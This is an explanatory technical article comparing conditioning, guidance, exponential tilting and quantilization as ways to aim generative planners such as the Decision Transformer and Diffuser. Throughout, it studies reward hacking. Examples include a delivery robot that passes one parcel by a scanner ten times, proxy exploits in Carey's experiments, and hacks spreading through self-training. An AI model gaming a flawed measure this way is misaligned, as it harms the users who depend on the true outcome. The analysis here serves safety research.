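# Objectives as Conditioning Signals and Guidance Terms in Generative Planners

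## Generative planners and two ways to give them a target

A generative planner is a model that learns from recorded behavior what plans tend to look like, then plans by generating a new one. It is a kind of deep generative model, which the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over complex data and can then produce new examples resembling that data. A planner produces courses of action, such as a robot arm's movements or a route through a maze, rather than the images or text of the best-known applications.

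Without a target, a generative planner produces typical plans, which are seldom what its user wants. Classical planning sets the target with a scoring function, which gives each plan a number, and searches for a plan that scores as high as possible. Generative planners mostly use one of two other methods. The target can be a condition, so that the model samples from plans that fit a stated fact, such as "a plan that earned this return". It can also be a guidance term, which pushes the plan toward the target while the model is generating it. Both methods change the distribution from which the model samples, but the sampling is still random.

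### One task, solved twice

In a directed graph of 20 nodes with one marked as the goal, a route search can find the route that reaches the goal in the fewest steps. It needs the list of edges and a scoring function, which here is minus the number of steps. The search extends partial routes outward from the start, shortest first, and drops any route that reaches a node in more steps than one it already has. It stops when it reaches the goal, and no shorter route exists than the one it returns.

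Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) solved the same task with a generator in *Decision Transformer*. They recorded 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with no expert demonstrations. Each walk earned −1 per step until it reached the goal and 0 after that, so its total reward was minus the number of steps it took to arrive. They used these walks to train a small model of the GPT type, the design behind many language models, to predict the next node, the next move and the reward still to come.

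Chen and colleagues then asked the model for short paths. Because the model had no information about the length of the shortest path, they let it predict the reward still to come and multiplied its prediction for a path of k steps by (11 − k)¹⁰. This weight favors a two-step path over a five-step path by a factor of about 58. The model then generated moves that fitted the favored length, and its paths were nearly as short as the best possible. Of these paths, 15.8% occurred in none of the recorded walks; the model had joined pieces of several poor walks into one good route. Most of the others must have been stretches that some random walk already contained, so on a graph this small a good part of the success was recall. Still, the model had no map, and no step of the procedure compared whole routes.

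### Trajectories, returns and fixed datasets

A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions, with the rewards where someone has recorded them:

τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …)

The state sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and the reward rₜ is a number for how well that step went. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The return-to-go is the sum from a given step onward, so if each step has a reward of −1, a walk that will take three more steps to reach the goal has a return-to-go of −3.

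Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn behavior with a high expected return, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories that an earlier policy (a rule for choosing actions) collected, and it cannot test anything before deployment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where records of past treatment are plentiful but letting a half-trained policy treat patients is unacceptable.

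A learner can only improve on the data by acting differently from it, but its estimates are least reliable for those different actions. Levine and colleagues call this problem distributional shift and show how quickly the resulting errors can accumulate. Suppose a policy copies correct actions and errs with probability ε in situations like the recorded ones. Over H steps, the best general bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε, because one error can lead to unfamiliar situations where more errors follow. If the learner can also collect the correct actions for situations it reaches itself, the bound grows only as Hε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 100 mistakes to 1.

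A generative planner begins by modeling the dataset as it is. If a single policy π collected the data, in an environment that moves from one state to the next with probability T, the trajectories follow the distribution

p(τ) = d₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states. What the generator learns is an approximation to this, and that learned distribution is the prior, p(τ): the distribution over plans before anyone imposes a target. The formula makes plain that the prior mixes two kinds of information, how the world responds to actions and what the people or programs behind the data were in the habit of doing. Nothing in it marks a plan as good.

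To measure how far one distribution lies from another, the field mostly uses the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = the average, over draws τ from p, of log p(τ) − log q(τ).

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and exchanging p and q generally changes its value. During training, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows, minimizing D(data ‖ model) is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded examples as probable as possible under the model. This quantity becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a region where the data have some, so a well-fitted generator keeps a little probability on everything in its data, including mistakes. After training, D(steered ‖ prior) measures how far a target has moved the planner from the behavior it learned.

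### Sequence models and diffusion models

The generator in the graph task was a sequence model. Such a model cuts a trajectory into small units called tokens and uses the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A network, now usually a transformer, outputs a probability for every possible next token. The planner samples one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. Each of these distributions sums to one by construction, so the probability of a complete plan is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The drawback is that the order is fixed. The model must choose its first action before any later state exists, and information about how the plan should end can influence that action only if it comes earlier in the sequence. Chen and colleagues therefore put the return-to-go before each state and action, rather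 than the reward after them.

A diffusion model has no such order. It turns random noise into a plan over many small steps. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced a planner of this kind called Diffuser. It represents a plan as a table with one column per time step, holding the state and the action, and revises all the columns together, so a goal in the last column can shape the action in the first. The robot or simulated agent executes the first action, observes the new state, and plans again.

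Training consists of spoiling good examples and learning to undo the damage. The developer takes a recorded plan x, picks a noise level, and mixes:

noisy plan = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and α runs from nearly 1, where the plan is almost clean, down to nearly 0, where only noise remains. The network receives the noisy plan and the noise level and learns to predict ε. Modest as this exercise looks, it yields the slope of the whole distribution. For one known x, the noisy plan has a bell-shaped density around √α · x, and the gradient of the log of that density is −ε/√(1 − α). Many clean plans could of course have led to the same noisy one. But the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of ε over all of them, and averaging their gradients in the same way gives the gradient for noisy plans as a whole. Hence the relation that An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*,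 use to describe current diffusion planners:

∇ log p(noisy plan) ≈ −(predicted noise) / √(1 − α)

Statisticians call this gradient of the log density the score of the distribution, which is unrelated to the scoring function of a search. It "points in the direction of steepest local increase of log-density" (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026), toward plans that look more like the data. Sampling follows it from noise to plan, usually adding a little fresh noise at each step so that repeated runs give different plans. A density must add up to one over all possible plans, which requires a constant that nobody can compute for large problems, but this constant drops out of the gradient, so sampling doesn't need it.

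### Conditioning and guidance

Conditioning means sampling from the prior after Bayes' rule has restricted or reweighted it to fit a stated fact E:

p(τ | E) = p(τ) · p(E | τ) / p(E)

If two plans fit the fact equally well, the one that was twice as probable before is still twice as probable afterwards. Developers usually store the fact next to each trajectory during training and supply the value they want at run time, instead of evaluating this formula. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) did this in *π0.7* for a general-purpose robot model from Physical Intelligence. They labeled training episodes with their length, a quality rating from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, which let them include failures in the data. At run time, they prompt for fast, high-quality, mistake-free work. If the fact concerns part of the plan itself, such as its final position, a diffusion planner can hold that entry of the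 table fixed and fill in the rest. Janner and colleagues compare this to image inpainting, the repair of a missing patch in a picture.

Guidance is a term added at each sampling step that pushes the sample toward a target. In a diffusion planner the natural place for it is next to the gradient that the sampler already follows:

direction of the step = ∇ log p(τ) + w · g(τ)

where g is the push and the guidance weight w sets its strength. With w = 0 the planner samples from the prior. If g is the gradient of log p(E | τ), then w = 1 aims at plain conditioning on E, and a larger w presses harder than Bayes' rule would. So the two methods overlap, and guidance can serve as a way of conditioning. Janner and colleagues obtained g from a second network, which they trained to predict the return of a partly denoised plan. The reward enters only through this second network, and one trained planner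 can therefore serve several tasks in the same environment.

Both methods are still in use. An and Zhou (November 2026) name return conditioning and reward guidance as the ways to make a diffusion planner favor good plans. On physical robots, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a policy on both good and bad data, with an extra input that indicates whether an action was better than usual. They report more than twice the throughput on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, and about half the failures. Conditioning does not account for all of this improvement, because their procedure also collects new experience and human corrections. But when they compared conditioning with the policy gradient, a more traditional way of training on the same kind of feedback, conditioning performed much better.

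### Four plans and a flawed measure

To see the contrast with maximization, suppose a planner has only four plans to choose from, and the user measures their returns with an instrument that is accurate for three of them.

| Plan | Prior probability | Measured return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.09 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0.01 | 10 | −5 |

A delivery robot's return might be measured by a scanner that counts parcels. Plans A, B and C deliver one, two and four parcels. Plan D runs a single parcel past the scanner ten times and ruins the parcel. The measured return is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the user wants, and plan D exploits the fact that the scanner can count the same parcel more than once.

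A maximizer of the measured return picks D, which has the highest measured return at 10, and the user gets −5 when 4 was available. It would pick D even if the plan's prior probability were one in a million. A generator without any target draws D once in a hundred times, and its plans are safe but rather poor, with an average measured return of 1.66 and an average true return of 1.51. Moving all the probability onto D gives a KL divergence, D(steered ‖ prior), of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, whereas moving it all onto C, the plan the user would choose, gives about 2.4. The reverse divergence, D(prior ‖ steered), is infinite in both cases, because the steered planner never produces some plans that the prior does.

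The prior gives D a low probability only because D is rare in the data, regardless of whether D is a good plan. If the earlier robots had discovered the scanner trick and used it daily, D would be the typical plan. The prior would also give a low probability to an excellent, honest plan that had rarely been tried.

In the example, the measure is flawed, but a maximizer can also exploit errors in a learned model of the world. Janner and colleagues point out that powerful optimizers tend to do this, so their plans often look more like adversarial examples (inputs that exploit a network's errors) than good trajectories. Chen and colleagues conjecture that their generator doesn't need the usual safeguards of offline reinforcement learning because it never optimizes a learned function and so doesn't exploit that function's errors. This is plausible for a planner that only samples, but less reassuring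 when a target strongly shifts the prior, because the probability of rare plans with extreme scores then rises the most.

The form of the target also affects where a generator's goal is stored. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), a LessWrong post, characterizes general-purpose search by its ability to take in a new goal and return a plan for it. In the route search, the goal is an explicit input, the goal node, which anyone can replace. A guided planner is similar because the function that supplies the push is separate from the prior. It is less clear where a conditioned generator's goal is stored. The user supplies a number, but the network's weights determine what that number means in terms of plans, based on the trajectories that had that label in training. If every trajectory with a measured return of 10 was a case of plan D, then a request for a return of 10 is a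 request for plan D.

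## Thresholds, exponential weights and quantilization

How much harm a flawed measure does depends on the rule that turns measured returns into a choice. Let r(τ) be the measured return of plan τ. A planner can use it in four ways:

- Condition on one value: keep the plans with r(τ) = v, in their prior proportions.
- Condition on a threshold: keep the plans with r(τ) ≥ t, in their prior proportions.
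- Tilt exponentially: sample each plan with probability p(τ) · exp(λ r(τ)) / Z, where λ sets how strongly the return counts and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.
- Maximize: take the plan with the largest r(τ).

For the delivery robot's four plans, the rules give these results (rounded):

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average measured return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
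| Prior alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| Return equal to 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Return of at least 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Tilt, λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 5.1 | −0.5 |
| Tilt, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 9.7 | −4.7 |
| Maximize | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −5 |

With the threshold, only C and D remain, with prior probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. C is therefore sampled 90% of the time, and the true average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1. With λ = 1, plan D has a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220, while the other three plans have a combined weight of about 9.

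Conditioning on exactly 4 works best here, but only because the scanner trick happens to read 10. If the robot had run its parcel past the scanner four times instead of ten, the trick would also read 4, and conditioning on 4 would not separate it from the honest plan.

A gentler tilt hardly helps. The true average peaks at about 1.52, near λ = 0.05, and then falls. A formula in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, explains why. Under a tilt, the odds between two plans are their prior odds multiplied by exp(λ × the difference in measured return). D's measured return is 6 higher than C's, so any λ large enough to raise C's probability noticeably above those of A and B raises D's much more, and D overtakes C at λ = 0.37.

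### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice of weight, but it solves a standard optimization problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer. They then train a language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the notation for plans, the trained distribution π maximizes

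J(π) = (average of r under π) − β · D(π ‖ p)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider this objective without the penalty. The best π then puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, and it does so even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best π is the exponential tilt with λ = 1/β.

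The proof takes three lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same argument for the trajectories of AI agents. Call the tilted distribution p\*, so that log p\* = log p + r/β − log Z. Solve this for r, and substitute it into the objective:

J(π) = β log Z − β · D(π ‖ p\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = p\* and negative otherwise, so only p\* maximizes the sum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero makes β · log(π/p) equal to r plus a constant.

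The tilt therefore reaches a given average measured return with the smallest possible KL divergence from the prior. On the four plans, the tilt with λ = 0.5 averages 5.1 at a divergence of 1.2 nats, whereas the threshold at 4 averages only 4.6 at 2.3 nats. The tilt needs less divergence because it adds probability to D, where a small increase raises the average measured return the most. But its true average is far worse than the threshold's, even though it moves only about half as far from the prior. A planner's divergence from the prior is therefore a poor guide to how much true return is lost.

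Korbak and colleagues prefer to interpret the tilt as Bayesian inference. Suppose a judge accepts each plan with probability exp(λ(r(τ) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest return any plan can have. By Bayes' rule, the accepted plans follow exactly the tilted distribution, so the tilt is a kind of conditioning on the judge's acceptance. With λ = 1, the judge accepts D every time and C about once in 400. If the requirement is all or nothing, such as never producing a curse word, Korbak and colleagues replace the exponential with 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest. This keeps the acceptable outputs in their original proportions, as a threshold does. Charlie Steiner's later comparison of conditioning with reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on the same choice of weights.

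### Order and scale

A threshold depends only on the order of the plans. If f is any strictly increasing function, then r(τ) ≥ t exactly when f(r(τ)) ≥ f(t), so applying f to both the returns and the threshold leaves the same plans in the group. A tilt also depends on the distances between returns. If the robot's developer records the natural logarithm of the parcel count instead of the count, a tilt with λ = 1 multiplies each prior probability by the count. Plan D then gets 0.06 instead of 0.96, and the true average is 1.65 instead of −4.7, although the ranking of the plans is the same. Counting in half-parcels doubles every return, which has the same effect as doubling λ.

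Someone who trusts an instrument to rank plans, but not to measure how much better one is than another, therefore has a reason to prefer a threshold. But a threshold also ignores real differences above the line. If D actually delivered ten parcels, the threshold at 4 would still pick it only one time in ten, and the tilt with λ = 1 would deliver about twice as many parcels on average.

### Taylor's quantilizer

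Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the threshold into a general decision rule, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* announced before a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the options by measured value and samples from the best fraction q of a trusted base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer. If the cutoff falls within a group of equally good options, the closed-form definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes just enough of that group's probability to bring the total to q. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 keeps all of D's base probability of 0.01 and 0.04 of C's 0.09, so it picks D with probability 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

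Its appeal is a guarantee that needs no knowledge of what is wrong with the measure. Let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Every plan in the top fraction keeps at most its prior probability, divided by q, and every other plan gets zero. So for each plan

Q(τ) ≤ p(τ) / q

and adding this up over the plans in any event E gives Q(E) ≤ p(E)/q. Now let c(τ) ≥ 0 be a hidden cost, which nobody has to be able to measure. Multiply both sides of the inequality by c(τ) and sum over all plans: the expected cost under Q is at most 1/q times the expected cost under p. In the example, the scanner overstates D by 15 and the other plans by nothing, so the prior's expected hidden cost is 0.15. With q = 0.1 it is 1.5, exactly ten times as much. The guarantee can't be any tighter than that.

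Conditioning on a threshold t is quantilization with q equal to the prior probability of reaching t. A user who fixes q knows in advance that no plan's probability will be multiplied by more than 1/q, but one who fixes an ambitious t may not notice how small q has become. For the four plans, a threshold of 10 means q = 0.01 and a factor of 100. Conditioning on a single value has the same bound, with that value's probability in place of q. Keeping the best of N samples multiplies no plan's probability by more than N.

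A tilt multiplies the probability of a plan by exp(λ r(τ))/Z. If the returns have no upper limit, neither does this factor. In the example, λ = 1 multiplies D's probability by 96, and the result depends on the size of the error. If the robot learns to run its parcel past the scanner twenty times, D's probability under the tilt with λ = 0.5 rises from 0.38 to 0.99, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 still picks D one time in ten.

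Quantilization also gives the highest measured return of any rule with the same limit on worst-case hidden harm. An adversary who chooses where to hide the harm will put it on the plan whose probability the rule has raised by the largest factor, so limiting the worst case requires limiting that factor. If the factor can't exceed 1/q, a rule maximizes measured return by raising the probability of the highest-scoring plans by the full factor of 1/q and dropping the others.

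The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are mostly harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends Taylor's theorems to hidden effects that can be harmful or beneficial. If both the hidden harms and the hidden benefits of plans are unbounded, only plain imitation has a guarantee, because harms and benefits may balance in the demonstrations and a quantilizer can keep the harmful plans while dropping the ones that offset them. If hidden harm is bounded but hidden benefit is not, either imitation or outright maximization has the best guarantee.

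Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that could be exploited. A car that should have climbed out of a valley earned reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could collect points endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, learners that maximized the proxy exploited it, and the quantilizers did better on the true reward. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. Small datasets may explain part of the weaker results, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four. Carey's quantilizers were also networks trained on sampled demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that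 the theorems describe.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound is relative to the base distribution. If the demonstrators cause a disaster once in 10,000 plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one in every 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. A learned base adds errors of its own. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that a KL penalty toward a learned imitation of a trusted policy can be weaker than a penalty toward the policy itself. Because the imitator is trained on finite data, it can't rule out strange actions that the demonstrator would never take, and an optimizer can select them. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action probability only when it is confident that the demonstrator might take it. Otherwise it asks for help,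 so it needs continuing human supervision.

A planner that quantilizes each of n decisions separately can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by (1/q)ⁿ, which is ten billion for ten decisions at q = 0.1. A conditioned generator can avoid this within a single plan by sampling each token from the exact distribution given the past and the event E. By the chain rule, the whole plan then follows p(τ | E), and its probability rises by a factor of at most 1/p(E). The generator loses this protection if it replans after every action and takes the top tenth of the remaining options each time. Across many separate plans, the expected total harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution if harms simply add up, but the risk of a harm that requires a particular combination of choices can still compound.

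The result also depends on the choice of q. On the four plans, the true average is highest at q = 0.1, then falls to −0.5 at q = 0.02 and −5 at q = 0.01. Over the same values, the measured average rises from 4.6 to 7 to 10. A developer who tunes q by the measured return would therefore see improvement while the true average falls, which is the risk that *Embedded Agency* describes. The survey adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method in any successor it builds. MIRI is more hopeful on a related point, arguing that a quantilizer will rarely hand a task over to a maximizer if the base distribution makes doing so very unlikely. That is correct, but it depends on the quality of the base distribution.

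### Marks's case for return-conditioned agents

Sam Marks applied these ideas to agents like the Decision Transformer in a 2022 post, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Direct optimization of a learned measure tends to produce abnormal results. An image optimized to make a classifier report "cat" is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur.
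2. A generative model conditioned on the caption "cat" produces a normal-looking cat, because it samples from the images it has learned.
3. A generator trained on human behavior and conditioned on a high return should likewise act as a successful human would.
4. Human behavior reflects values that the reward leaves out. If the demonstrators never knock over vases, the agent is unlikely to do so, even where the reward would favor it.
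5. Such an agent can do little better than the best humans in its data. To improve, it has to act, add its own episodes to the dataset and train on the mixture, as the online decision transformer does.
6. This further training will bring new behavior, but gradually, so people have time to notice the bad kinds and discourage them.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which holds only to the extent that the demonstrations are clean. The sixth depends on what "condition on high reward" means, and Marks distinguishes three options. A developer can name a fixed return that would be satisfactory, aim at a percentile of the returns so far, or sample with a bias proportional to exp(reward). Marks compares the first to a satisficer, an agent that settles for good enough. He calls the second a quantilizer and considers it the most promising version. The third is the exponential tilt, which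 makes Marks more nervous because it can choose a very rewarding action no matter how unlikely that action was in the data.

The three options behave differently when the agent trains on its own output. Suppose the generator learns perfectly and its new plans replace the old data. Conditioning on a fixed return changes nothing after the first round, because conditioning twice is the same as conditioning once. A percentile threshold, however, rises with the returns in the data. On the four plans, D has probability 0.10 in the top tenth after one round and 1 after two. Marks suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human episodes. With a share of half, D's probability goes from 0.10 to 0.55 and then to 1, so it reaches 1 only one round later.

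Tilts accumulate, so k rounds with the same λ are equivalent to one tilt with kλ. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point for language models, where resetting the reference model k times should lead to the same optimum as a single penalty of β/k. In its experiments, the measured reward roughly matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes the difference to the training path, which the formula for the optimum does not describe.

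In the comments on Marks's post, Marks and a commenter disagreed about how fast a hack would spread through an agent's behavior. The commenter imagined an agent whose returns cluster around 100 until it finds a hack worth 10,000. The commenter argued that a single such episode shows the agent's earlier estimate of its returns was wrong, so its behavior could change at once. Marks replied that the agent imitates past episodes that reached the target and does not try to maximize its chance of reaching it. Among 10,000 stored episodes, the top 5% are 500, and only one of them is the hack, so a model that always hacked would predict the other 499 very badly.

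Marks has the stronger argument about the first update, provided the training procedure takes its target from the stored episodes. But each time the agent's own episodes fully replace the stored ones, quantilization at 5% can multiply the hack's share by 20, from 0.01% to 0.2%, then 4%, then 80%. People would have tens of thousands of episodes in which to catch the hack, and they would know to check those with the highest returns, because the hacks are always among them.

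Marks calls these arguments suggestive sketches and lists several objections. Unfamiliar inputs may produce unfamiliar behavior, although image and text models of the time still gave normal-looking output when prompted with gibberish. A model may also represent human behavior unintuitively, for example as planning three steps ahead in a human-like model of the world, and a small change to four steps might produce surprising behavior. Deception or reward hacking may be so close to good behavior in probability that a slight shift could reach it. The method also does not prevent a trained network from developing its own aims.

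### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty is meant to keep a planner where its measured reward is reliable, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it cannot do so with some kinds of error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. For a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z is infinite for every positive λ, so the exponential tilt doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum.

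Instead, there is a family of policies with arbitrarily high measured reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Raising the probability that the reward exceeds some large t to c/t adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence this adds is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)), which goes to zero as t grows because in a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t. Suppose the probability of exceeding t is 1/t². A policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 plans gains about 20 in average measured reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. It behaves normally in all the other plans, so its average true value is about the same as before. The KL divergence stays small because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. For those extreme plans, the ratio itself is ten million, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would allow ten.

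A quantilizer can still fail to improve on its base distribution. Kwa and colleagues also study conditioning on U ≥ t as t rises. If the error is independent of the true value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, a very high measurement almost always reflects a large error, and the average true value returns to that of the base. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average true value rises without limit, provided V has no upper bound. A similar result holds for a weakening KL penalty. The independence assumption matters. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every true value but is large only when the true value lies between −1 and 1. Most of the plans that pass the threshold, however high it is, come from that mediocre range.

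Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for language and found mostly light ones. An adversarial search also found no way to get extreme rewards at low divergence. A policy that used the best input from the search 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of divergence and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Optimizing against reward models had still made outputs worse in earlier experiments, so they suspect that the errors depend on the true value. They also caution that the low-divergence policies are only one family of policies with high reward, and that training might not find them.

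Changing the divergence penalty can keep the measured reward bounded. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and so penalizes extreme ratios much more. The best policy then weights outputs by a truncated power of the reward rather than an exponential. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence bounds the measured reward for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones, though not power laws such as 1/t². As the order of the Rényi divergence goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity a quantilizer caps. Under that cap, the average measured reward stays finite whenever the base distribution's average is finite, even with a power-law tail.

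## Return-conditioned sequence models and how closely they hit the requested return

The rules compared so far assume that a planner can sample exactly from its reweighted prior. In practice, a network learns an approximation of the reweighting from recorded episodes. A user can test how good the approximation is by requesting a return, running the planner and comparing the return it achieves with the one requested.

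### From commands to sequence models

Conventional reinforcement learning often trains a network to predict the return that will follow an action. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) instead gave the network the state and a command, such as a return of 200 within 300 steps, and had it output a probability for each action. Any past episode can supply training examples, because even one that earned only 12 points shows how to earn 12 points. The developer picks a step, adds up the rewards that followed, counts the remaining steps, and trains the network to predict the recorded action from the state and these two numbers.

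Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) built a method on the same observation in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) treats the method as the version of upside-down reinforcement learning in which the command contains only a return. Removing the command leaves behavioral cloning, or plain imitation.

The upside-down agents collected their own data. They kept their best episodes, aimed for returns between the average return of those episodes and one standard deviation above it, and added the new episodes to the data. On LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, one trained agent's average return had a correlation of about 0.98 with the requested return, although the later stages of training had used mostly high-return episodes. Some agents failed to produce very low returns when asked. A high correlation also doesn't show that returns were close to the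 requests, since a planner that always achieved half of the requested return would have a correlation of 1.

Srivastava and colleagues got inconsistent results when they simply appended the command to the state. Their networks became more reliable when the command multiplied signals inside the network, which makes it harder for the network to learn to ignore the command. Researchers later ran into the same problem with the Decision Transformer.

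### The Decision Transformer step by step

Chen and colleagues used a fixed dataset and a transformer. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the return-to-go, R̂ₜ, for every step of each recorded episode.
2. Write the episode as R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂ and so on. Learned linear layers, one each for returns, states and actions, turn every item into a vector of the same length, and the model adds a code for the time step.
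3. Feed the model the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K was 30 for most of the Atari video games.
4. At each state token, train the model to predict the recorded action from the tokens up to that point. The loss is cross-entropy (minus the log of the recorded action's predicted probability) for discrete actions such as joystick moves, and squared error for continuous ones such as motor torques.
5. To use the trained model, set R̂₁ to the desired return, such as 1 for success in a task that pays 1 or 0, or the return of an expert.
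6. Execute the action that the model outputs, and observe the reward and the next state.
7. Subtract the reward from the return-to-go, append the result and the new state to the sequence, and ask for the next action. Repeat until the episode ends.

After a request for 100 and a first reward of 3, for example, the model chooses its second action with a return-to-go of 97.

### The policy that unlimited data would produce

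Let g be the return-to-go and s the state, or the whole recent history if the model sees it. For each combination of s and g, the average cross-entropy is the sum of two terms. One is the entropy of the recorded actions, which the network can't change. The other is D(P(· | s, g) ‖ π(· | s, g)), the KL divergence between the recorded actions and the network's. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the second term falls to zero, so the network's policy π(a | s, g) equals P(a | s, g). Bayes' rule then gives

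π(a | s, g) = P(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The first factor is the policy that generated the data. The fraction is how often episodes earned g after taking action a in s, divided by how often they earned g from s overall. For small problems, Srivastava and colleagues compute the product by counting what share of the recorded segments that began in s and earned g had a as their first action.

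Suppose 100 recorded episodes pass through a junction. Ninety go left, and 9 of those earn 10 points. Ten go right, and 5 of those earn 10 points. A return-conditioned model asked for 10 points goes left with probability 9/14, or 64%, because it imitates the 14 episodes that earned 10 points. Most of those went left because most episodes did. A planner that maximizes the chance of earning 10 points would go right, where the success rate is 50% rather than 10%.

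Whether this hurts performance depends on why 9 of the left-going episodes succeeded and 81 did not. If the 9 succeeded because of later moves and the environment is predictable, the model will make those moves too, because it is conditioned on the return-to-go at every step. If they succeeded by luck, going left will usually fail, which is the problem the title of *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) refers to.

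A network trained with squared error learns the average of the recorded actions for s and g, not the distribution the formula gives. If half of the successful episodes steered left around a tree and half steered right, the average action leads into the tree. If no recorded episode earned g from s, as with a request for 7 parcels in the delivery robot's data, both probabilities in the formula's fraction are zero, so it is undefined. The planner's behavior then depends on how the network happens to interpolate.

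Chen and colleagues tested how closely their Decision Transformer matches a model that imitates only a subset of the data. They trained a plain imitator on the 10% of the data with the highest returns, which amounts to a learned quantilizer with q = 0.1. Across eight datasets from simulated robots, the imitator had an average normalized return of 56.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.1, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. In another task, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random moves succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, and an imitator trained only on the successful episodes succeeded 95.1% of the time.

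The two methods differed more on Atari, where the dataset was small. On Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and the model that imitated the top 10% of the data scored 28.5, on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to better generalization, because their model learns from all the episodes, including those with returns far from the one requested.

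### Simpler networks and a search over the same kind of model

Return conditioning does not require a transformer. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) used a network with two hidden layers and no memory of earlier steps, and appended the target to the state. On the locomotion tasks of D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, this network averaged a normalized return of 54.7, against 57.0 for the Decision Transformer and 39.6 for plain imitation. Conservative Q-learning, a conventional offline method that learns cautious estimates of each action's value, reached 63.0.

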